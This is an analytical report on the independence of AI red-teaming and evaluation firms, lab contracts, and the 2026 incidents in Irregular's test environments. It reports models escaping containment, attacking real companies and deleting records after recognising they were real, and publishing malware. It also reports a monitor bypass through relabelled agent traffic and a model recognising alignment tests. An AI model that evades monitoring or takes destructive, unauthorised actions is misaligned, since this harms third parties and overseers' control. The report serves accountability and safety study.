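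Labs reasonably fear leaks, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, an evaluator who reports that a lab's monitoring misses certain attacks may have to explain how the monitoring works. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, however. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while new firms needed its approval for their reports until they had learned how its models work.

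OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It would usually remove secret details, and evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. This is much less strict than the written approval required in its 2025 extracts. OpenAI may have changed its contracts, or it may have been describing how it uses an approval right it still has.

Payment varies too. METR has said it takes no money from frontier labs, Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to embed evaluators, though Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

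The table compares these terms with what the public knows about Gray Swan's work for labs.

| Term | OpenAI's outside assessors | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Gray Swan's work for labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public models by default; early versions or fewer safeguards where needed | Employee-like access for METR | Private contests sometimes use models without guardrails |
| Payment | Offered to all; never depends on results | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no lab money | Fees not public |
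| Secrecy | Covers unreleased models and the contract itself | Full terms not public | Entrants in private contests sign non-disclosure agreements; the company's own terms not public |
| Publication | Written approval in the 2025 extracts; removal of secret details, according to OpenAI in 2026 | METR publishes its assessments; new firms need sign-off | Terms not public |

Haize Labs' contract terms with AI labs are not public either, so a customer comparing the two firms can't tell whether either has promised a lab not to disclose a fault in a model the customer uses.

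### Gray Swan's place in system cards

In May 2026 Link reported that Gray Swan had more than 20 customers and that 11 recent system cards cited it, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The funding announcement doesn't list the cards or explain what Gray Swan did for each one.

When a lab's system card cites Gray Swan, the company may have attacked the model, or the lab may have run one of Gray Swan's benchmarks without the company's involvement. Anthropic reported Shade results for Claude Opus 4.8 both with and without added safeguards, which was fairly informative. But a lab writes its own system card and chooses which results to include, and it isn't public whether Gray Swan can correct a misleading description of its work.

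The citations also help Gray Swan sell its products. Jake Flomenberg, a partner at one of the firms that led the May investment, said that being named in system cards set Gray Swan apart from other security companies, and that corporate security teams were now applying the labs' standard to their own AI. If a lab stopped hiring Gray Swan, the company could therefore lose other business as well as the lab's fee, because its other customers might ask why.

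The number of customers is a poor measure of how much Gray Swan depends on the labs. A hypothetical company with 20 customers might have three labs paying $2 million a year each and 17 businesses paying $100,000 each. The labs would make up 15 per cent of its customers but supply 78 per cent of its income. Gray Swan didn't disclose its own proportions in the announcement, so its dependence could be much lower or higher.

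### Kolter's and Hendrycks's interests

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, helps oversee OpenAI, one of the company's customers. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and the next month became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Kolter remained chair of the committee and a director of the nonprofit that controls the business, but became only an observer on the board of the business.

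So Kolter may have to judge a model's safety partly based on tests by his own company, Gray Swan. Gray Swan also has an extra reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI. Link names OpenAI as a user of Gray Swan's platform and quotes Kolter, but doesn't mention his position at OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rule on when he must step aside from decisions that involve Gray Swan.

There is a decent argument for appointing Kolter to the safety committee. Few people know as much about jailbreaks, and a committee without that expertise might miss obvious problems. Gray Swan's contest results don't suggest consistent favouritism towards OpenAI either, since an Anthropic model did best in late 2025 and an OpenAI model did best in November 2026. Still, OpenAI could publish a recusal rule with little difficulty.

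Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, faced a similar complaint in 2024. He had a stake in Gray Swan while the centre's political arm was sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. The bill would have required outside audits, and critics argued that Gray Swan could profit from this requirement. Hendrycks announced in July that he was giving up the stake, and California's governor vetoed the bill in September. Kolter has kept both his position at Gray Swan and his formal role at a company that already gives it business.

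### Do labs act on what outsiders find?

A tester's independence matters less if the lab ignores the results. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues looked for evidence that labs act on test results. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

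The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard by the labs' own published standards. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 per cent), the researchers found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate.

The study counted a company as responding only if it described a particular change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the outside finding. Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot explains how to make a poison, and the next version refuses. If the lab never mentions the report, the study counts no response, even if the report prompted the change.

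The 86 per cent is therefore not the share of findings that labs ignored. Labs that sponsor Gray Swan's contests, for example, can train against the attacks without announcing it. But outsiders can't tell whether a lab fixed a problem privately or left it alone, and a customer deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know.

The researchers also found little evidence of government action. They documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

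The Belfer Center study also couldn't cover the private reports that red-teaming companies give their clients. Labs might act on more of those findings because they paid for them, or on fewer because nobody outside is watching.

Labs can choose to document how they respond to outside reviewers. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it invited outside assessors to review an experiment in which it had trained the models to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI changed the experiment after their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. However, the assessors were reviewing the lab's method, and a lab may find it harder to discuss a serious fault in a product.

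### What a tester can learn inside a lab

The best argument for contracts with labs is that some faults are almost impossible to find from outside. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes the results.

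The monitoring covered only activity that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one setting could give an agent's traffic a different label and let it bypass the monitoring. Prompting the public chatbot would not have revealed this fault. METR considered some of the faults it found "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

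Testers who can't see a model's reasoning can also place too much confidence in its answers. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately perform badly if it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that in 52 per cent of those tests its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control tests.

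Some dangers also arise before a model reaches the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by OpenAI's models during internal testing. Apollo benefits from this argument because it hopes to do more embedded evaluation, but it is hard to dispute that tests on a finished model come too late to catch such incidents.

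A contract doesn't guarantee deep access. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days on site. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, and in November the company announced a broader programme with staff from four outside organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that nobody could read the company's internal messages. Apollo, one of the four,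 said its assessors had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them without prior approval.

That condition could easily discourage employees from reporting problems that managers didn't know about or didn't want to discuss. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

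METR's work also shows that evaluators can get access to a lab without taking its money. Its employees still need Anthropic's permission to enter the building and use the systems. A nonprofit with generous donors can afford to work unpaid by the lab more easily than a company with investors can.

### Critics of the evaluators

METR refuses the labs' money, but some people still doubt its independence. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading labs, Curi reports. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. A spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. METR had also recently hired someone from Anthropic.

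The labs reply that AI research has always been a small world and that their former employees are well qualified to test models. Both points are fair, and they apply to the founders of red-teaming companies too. Requiring experts to have no connection to any lab might leave hardly anyone to do the work. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, likewise found few organisations able to carry out rigorous and secure assessments, though its members also help to decide which organisations get the experience to do so.

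Radio and legal commentators have raised the same worry. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) said on NPR that there were open questions about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's way of admitting evaluators would create any meaningful oversight.

Bak-Coleman (2026) is much harsher. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, he argued that donors and a steady exchange of staff tie many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, to the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he criticised the group's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. He wrote that its check on employment misses recent jobs and pending offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a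 job at the company under review.

He also argued that the standard can't stop a lab from using future access as leverage. This seems to be his most important objection for red-teaming companies. A lab releases a new model every few months and can invite a different tester each time, so even without making threats it can put pressure on a company that has built its reputation on appearing in system cards.

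In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 people, including Florian Tramèr, asked labs to use evaluators that no lab owns or governs, that do no other significant business with labs, and that accept no payment tied to their findings. They also asked that funding continue after an unflattering report and that evaluators be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

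Gray Swan would probably fail the condition on other business, since labs already buy its products. Kolter's position at OpenAI would at least need disclosure. However, the letter concerns evaluators who judge a lab's safety practices from inside, and Gray Swan mostly attacks products. A lab that hires a company to attack its products doesn't expect an independent audit, but it misleads outsiders if it presents the company's report to them as one.

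*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted work second-party evaluation and reserves "third-party" for people who are independent of the developer. By that definition, much of Gray Swan's work for labs is second-party, as are the paid assessments that OpenAI calls third-party.

### Proposals to regulate and fund evaluators

Charnock and colleagues want labs and evaluators to agree on terms before an embedded assessment begins. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep control of the text. The lab could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that merely made the lab look bad. The evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions.

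They also discuss a weaker option, an exit clause that would let a lab block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place, along with its purpose and dates. More labs might agree to take part on those terms. But readers could easily mistake the announcement of a review for a good result, and the clause would be most useful to the labs with the worst results.

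To reduce conflicts of interest, the paper suggests that evaluators disclose their ties, rotate between labs and wait before joining a lab they have assessed. But an evaluator who has spent six months learning one lab's systems takes that knowledge away when they rotate, and a waiting period makes the job less attractive to people whom labs would want to hire.

Another proposal is for labs to promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed limits. Stanford's HAI research institute has proposed similar protection for researchers who test models without a contract, after finding that no major developer offered it comprehensively.

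Pooled funding would deal more directly with testers' dependence on repeat business. Several labs could pay into a common fund each year, and an outside body could choose the testers. A lab couldn't then punish a tester for a damaging report by cancelling the next contract. The lab could still obstruct access, so the fund would work best if testers also had a right of access.

Inspectors in some other industries have such a right. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and that government examiners work continuously at the largest American banks. Deep access to AI labs is possible without a contract, but outsiders currently usually rely on one because no comparable law exists.

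Laws are beginning to require outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its safety rules, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for qualified independent evaluators. Because the developer chooses and hires the auditor under the Illinois law, the auditor still has a financial incentive to please the developer.

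California's SB 53 lets labs design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do and gives government bodies a role in checking it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach and argues that California must strengthen the organisations that carry out evaluations. The field is small. One of the report's authors, for example, has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

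Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would create independent oversight outside the labs. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the bill would make verification a separate field, with work for security researchers, auditors and eventually insurers. Red-teaming companies would be obvious candidates for this work, which would give them income that didn't depend on pleasing any one lab.

More money won't help if nobody knows how to do the tests. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so talk of auditing labs' safety claims may be premature. Red-teaming companies have an easier task, since they can usually show that a particular jailbreak works, but a good record of finding jailbreaks doesn't qualify them to certify that a lab's AI is under control. The Center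 for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

Government testers also have problems with independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, now called CAISSI, had been told to report informally to a White House office. If the centre chose or paid outside testers, they could criticise a lab without risking their income, but they might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed the administration.

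## The 2026 failures in Irregular's test environments

Labs and outside testers also have to agree on how a test will run, including whether the test machines can reach the internet. In 2026, four labs learned that a contractor, Irregular, had left some of its test machines online by mistake, and that the labs' models had used the connection to break into real organisations' systems.

Irregular mostly measures how well AI models can attack other computer systems, whereas Gray Swan mostly attacks the models themselves. In a typical Irregular exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a simulated company network and find a hidden piece of information. Labs switch off some of the model's safeguards for these tests. After one evaluation for OpenAI, Irregular concluded that the o3 and o4-mini models posed no significant risk as tools for cyberattacks.

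Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) describes Irregular's founders, chief executive Dan Lahav and chief technology officer Omer Nevo, as engineers who until 2025 were best known for their success in debating competitions. Before they had anything to sell, academic founders such as Fredrikson and Kolter had published attacks that other researchers could repeat and criticise. Lahav and Nevo built their company's reputation through work for labs, which is harder for outsiders to check. By September 2026 the company had 50 employees and also worked for governments.

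### What the labs disclosed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed environment in one of its own tests by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and had then entered Hugging Face's systems. Irregular wasn't involved, but the news led Anthropic to check whether Claude had done anything similar.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's environment had an open connection.

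Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that it had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real but continued anyway.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

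Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while assembling records for METR to review. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The original review had used an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed some of them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. The final count was four incidents in seven runs.

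OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own case on 4 August. One of its models had exploited a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. Meta disclosed a case the next day. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that in two of those cases Gemini used credentials it had found in a public repository.

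| Lab | When the incidents happened | First public account | What its models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | 30 July | Four incidents, with data taken and some records deleted |
| OpenAI | Not public | 4 August | Exploited a real website and used its credentials |
| Meta | Early July | 5 August | Read information and changed a website's database |
| Google | May | 18 September | Entered three companies' systems; reportedly took no information |

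The UK AI Security Institute reported a different failure on 4 August. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities and sent deceptive e-mails, among other things. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

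### How the fault arose

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. At a London conference in November, Lahav said that Irregular hadn't configured the isolation controls, and he cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

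If the machines were supposed to be online, the labs were at fault for giving their models a false description of the test. If the machines were supposed to be isolated, Irregular set them up wrongly. OpenAI says its tests were meant to be isolated, and Irregular says it provided access unintentionally, so a setup error seems the better explanation. But a clear written agreement would have given both sides something to check the setup against.

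The name clash made matters worse. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but this time they missed a little-known web domain. The exercise was meant to test whether a model could help a dishonest employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular gave the models the internal addresses of the imitation target, and most stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real domain instead.

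Anthropic's prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. A model that couldn't reach its intended target still had instructions to break into a system and a working internet connection.

The earliest known incident happened about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic, not Irregular, discovered the problem, and the first two affected organisations it reached hadn't detected anything either. Irregular says a typical evaluation involves thousands of simulations and has to be finished in 48 to 72 hours. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The records of a hacking test are full of attacks, so an attack on the wrong target is hard to spot.

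That is a fair explanation for missing the attacks in the records, but a poor one for leaving the connection open. Either side could probably have found the fault by trying to load an ordinary website from a test machine before the tests began. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls preventing such access a matter of "basic control measures".

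### How much the models contributed

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, similarly treats them largely as a problem of managing a supplier. She argues that a model that attacks targets inside what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise required.

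By September Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

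The researchers also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the trials were simulated, they can't show how often the models would take such actions against a real company. Still, Irregular seems too generous to the models in claiming that the shared incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. A sealed environment would have prevented the damage, but it might have left Anthropic unaware of how Mythos 5 behaves when the evidence is mixed.

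### What each party changed

Irregular disabled the affected exercise and reviewed its records. It promised to do more manual checks of what models do, create an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and check fictional names repeatedly, since someone can register a matching domain after a test is designed. According to Semafor, it also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them. That makes the tests safer but less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

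Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target may look for another. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model acts outside the test's limits. Gray Swan's contests reduce a similar risk by giving agents imitation tools.

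Another condition is that testers should tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access. If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim of no access is false and gives the model a reason to treat any website it reaches as part of the simulation.

Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

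OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access, agrees on the limits of a test and learns about incidents. Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with the testing company on its changes. EconoTimes reports that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity.

### Several labs and one supplier

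Irregular worked for all four labs, so its mistake could reach all of them. Suppose that any supplier has a 5 per cent chance of making such an error in a year, and that an error affects all its customers. If four labs use four different suppliers, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab is affected is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%,$$

while the chance that all four are affected is only 1 in 160,000. If they share a supplier, both chances are 5 per cent. Sharing makes failures less frequent but more widespread.

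A shared supplier can also warn one lab about problems found at another. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a related one two days later. Four separate suppliers would have had no such direct way to pass on the warning. If labs stopped companies like Irregular from working for several of them at once, they would remove the shared risk but also lose this benefit.

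Anthropic says outside partners also offer more varied test environments than it could create alone. Bringing all the work in-house would not guarantee safety either, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test that OpenAI was running itself. The UK institute's failure came in the same month, so the difficulty of containing these models is not limited to one company.

A shared supplier's errors are harder to detect when they have no victims. If Irregular's exercises tested some hacking skill too little, several labs could underestimate that skill in their models at the same time, and comparing their results wouldn't reveal the mistake. A lab could guard against this by giving part of the work to a second supplier, but it would then have to trust another company with an unreleased model, which labs worried about leaks may not want to do.

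Irregular doesn't seem to have lost much business over the failures. Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic and OpenAI both thanked Irregular publicly and said they looked forward to working with it again. They may have felt partly responsible or had few other suppliers. Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson told Semafor that testers probably need new best practices, rather than treating Irregular's trouble as a simple failure to follow the rules.

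### Who disclosed the failures

Anthropic was the first to disclose and gave the most detail, including a public transcript of the Mythos 5 run. It also agreed to let METR investigate, with access to staff and to records beyond the incidents. OpenAI published its account six days after Irregular notified it. Google disclosed its case only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, about seven weeks after Irregular says it told all the affected labs.

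Irregular published its own account in August. The account focuses on the name clash and attributes the issue to a single test scenario, although Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. It doesn't discuss the malicious package or mention any outside review of Irregular's systems. The company promised a white paper on safer testing but in early November still hadn't given a publication date.

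Irregular also said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly before publishing. Google didn't comment until September. On 7 August, a journalist had asked Irregular whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. The company replied that its investigation was continuing and that it couldn't give further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Irregular had notified every affected lab in late July, as it later said, it already knew on 7 August that Google was affected.

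Irregular let Google decide when the public would find out about this failure, even though it happened in Irregular's own tests and had victims outside the AI industry. A contractor may have good reasons to let a customer speak first, and confidentiality terms may leave it no choice.

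## Acquisitions and funding rounds, 2024 to 2026

Between August 2024 and November 2026, larger companies agreed to buy five firms that attack or protect AI systems. Four of the buyers were security vendors, and the fifth was OpenAI, which bought Promptfoo, the maker of a popular free tool for testing AI applications. A firm can't refuse its owner the way a contractor such as Irregular can refuse a customer.

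### What the buyers paid

Only two of the buyers have published the price they paid for an individual firm. Palo Alto Networks reported in its annual accounts that Protect AI cost $634.5 million, including $607.4 million in cash. The early press estimate was about $500 million, a figure that Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) attributes to GeekWire.

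The $300 million figure in Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* was an estimate. Check Point later reported paying about $190 million in net cash. Net cash normally means the price minus any cash the acquired company held, and it may also exclude shares given to employees, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

Cisco completed two acquisitions in the quarter to October 2024, Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor, which secures cloud software. Together they cost $225 million, excluding any payments that depended on employees staying at Cisco (Cisco, 2024). Cisco gave no separate price for Robust Intelligence.

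CrowdStrike didn't disclose a price for Dreadnode, but Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler, a company that monitors AI agents. OpenAI didn't disclose a price for Promptfoo either. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites a valuation of about $119 million from the data company PitchBook, but a valuation usually comes from an earlier funding round and can be far from the sale price.

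| Firm | Buyer | Announced | Closed | Price and its source | Became part of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | 24 September 2024 | Under $225 million, Cisco's total for two purchases | Cisco AI Defense |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 28 April 2025 | 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million, company accounts | Prisma AIRS |
| Lakera | Check Point | 16 September 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | About $190 million net cash, company results | Check Point's AI security products |
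| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 9 March 2026 | Apparently by 16 March 2026 | Undisclosed; valued earlier at about $119 million, according to CRN | OpenAI Frontier |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | 2 November 2026 | Expected by the end of January 2027 | $95 million, press estimate cited by Otto | Falcon Guardian |

Sources differ on some of the dates. A Cisco blog post announced the completion of the Robust Intelligence deal on 24 September 2024, while a later Cisco page dates the purchase to October. The blog post is more likely to be right because Cisco updated it at the time. In *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, Deutscher (2026) dates CrowdStrike's announcement a day later than Otto does.

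One of the estimates for Protect AI and Lakera was too high and the other too low, so the $95 million estimate for Dreadnode is only a rough guide. Calcalist also mentions other deals in the same market: Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, and Tenable bought Apex.

### What the security vendors wanted

Palo Alto's accounts suggest that it wanted Protect AI's people, and the chance to build their technology into its own products, more than the technology as it stood. It valued the technology at $70 million, or 11 per cent of the price. It recorded $515.8 million as goodwill, the part of the price left after every asset that can be listed separately has been valued. Palo Alto attributed the goodwill mainly to Protect AI's workforce and the expected benefits of combining the two companies' products.

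Eleven months before it bought Protect AI, Palo Alto bought parts of QRadar, IBM's security-monitoring business, for $1.14 billion. It valued QRadar's customer relationships at $464 million and the technology at $12 million, whereas it listed no separate value for Protect AI's customers. Accounting rules don't let a company list a workforce as a separate asset, so the goodwill from the Protect AI deal can't show how much Palo Alto would have paid for the team alone.

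Palo Alto also gave Protect AI's employees $106.5 million in stock awards to replace the ones they had held. It treated $27.1 million of this as payment for past work and counted it towards the purchase price. The employees earn the other $79.4 million by staying. CrowdStrike will likewise pay part of the price for Dreadnode in stock that vests gradually as conditions are met. A researcher who left in the first few years would have to give up some of that money.

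Check Point paid roughly $2.7 million per employee for Lakera, which had about 70 employees. This was far more than it would cost to hire engineers individually, but Check Point also got a team that already worked together, a product on sale and a large collection of attacks. It looked at more than 20 start-ups before choosing Lakera.

The vendors also wanted a feature they could add to products their customers already had. Cisco (2024) planned to build Robust Intelligence's checks into its network and security products, where they could examine AI traffic as it passed through. If a hospital uses 12 AI applications from different suppliers, a start-up may have to connect its filter to each one separately, and some suppliers may not cooperate. A company that already handles the hospital's network traffic could in principle check all 12 at one point. Cisco told customers that this would let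 it see all their AI traffic. That is an advantage for security, although some customers may not want one supplier to see so much.

Many customers also prefer a single supplier, because each new one adds a contract, a security review and a dashboard to monitor. When it announced that the Protect AI deal had closed, Palo Alto Networks (2025) quoted Eric Moore of Leidos, a large government contractor, who said organisations could now "rely on a single vendor" for scanning, red teaming and runtime protection. Leidos was a partner of both companies, and Palo Alto chose the quotation, so it is weak evidence of what customers in general want. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, also said the purchase had helped start conversations with customers about AI security, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*.

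A customer with a single supplier has fewer ways to discover the supplier's mistakes, especially if it buys both its red-team tests and its filter from that supplier. The customer could pay another firm for an occasional test, but every acquisition leaves fewer firms to choose from.

### Why founders sell

The founders have mostly explained their sales publicly as a way to reach more customers. Ian Swanson of Protect AI and David Haber of Lakera both said a larger company would let them expand worldwide. Palo Alto says it has more than 70,000 customers and Check Point more than 100,000, and a start-up with 70 employees would need many years to sell to even a small share of them. These explanations come from sale announcements, which rarely include how much the founders made.

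The money probably mattered too. Suppose a founder owns 15 per cent of a company and can sell it today for $190 million, receiving $28.5 million. If the company stays independent, it has a one in five chance of selling later for $1 billion and otherwise ends up worthless. Refusing the offer is worth $30 million on average, slightly more than accepting it, but the founder has a four in five chance of getting nothing, so most people would sell. The company's investors can take such risks more often because they own shares in many start-ups, but they eventually have to return money to their own backers, usually through a sale or a stock market listing.

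Each acquisition also makes it harder for the remaining firms to compete. By September 2025, when Lakera agreed to sell to Check Point, Cisco and Palo Alto already offered rival products to many customers and could include an AI filter in a larger contract at little extra cost. A start-up that sells only the filter has to persuade customers to pay for it separately. Check Point had been interested in more than 20 start-ups, and those it didn't buy then had to compete with Lakera under its new owner.

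A specialist can lose its market quickly, as Robust Intelligence did after ChatGPT's release. A large vendor can far more easily survive a bad year in one part of its business.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, gave a more technical reason in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, writing that OpenAI would give them access to research on models and how those models run. An outside testing company usually sees only a model's inputs and outputs. At OpenAI, the founders could work on detecting attacks inside the system. No security vendor could offer them the chance to do this on its own frontier model.

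### What happened after the sales

After buying Robust Intelligence, Cisco made it the basis of AI Defense, which protects customers' AI applications, and of Foundation AI, a group that develops AI models for security work. Yaron Singer led Foundation AI when it started in 2025. Cisco still displays some of the firm's earlier research, including its work on extracting training data from chatbots and Tree of Attacks, its best-known attack, which anyone can still use.

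Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced Prisma AIRS on the same day as its plan to buy Protect AI, so it was already building its own product and used the purchase to speed up the work. Protect AI's founders and employees were due to join Palo Alto Networks. Swanson became vice-president of product for Prisma AIRS, which now combines model scanning, red teaming, runtime protection and security for AI agents.

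At least one of Protect AI's free tools, LLM Guard, was still available many months after the sale to Palo Alto closed, when Waibl and colleagues included it in their 2026 comparison of filters. Its availability doesn't mean anyone is improving it, however, and Palo Alto has little commercial reason to make it as good as the product it charges for.

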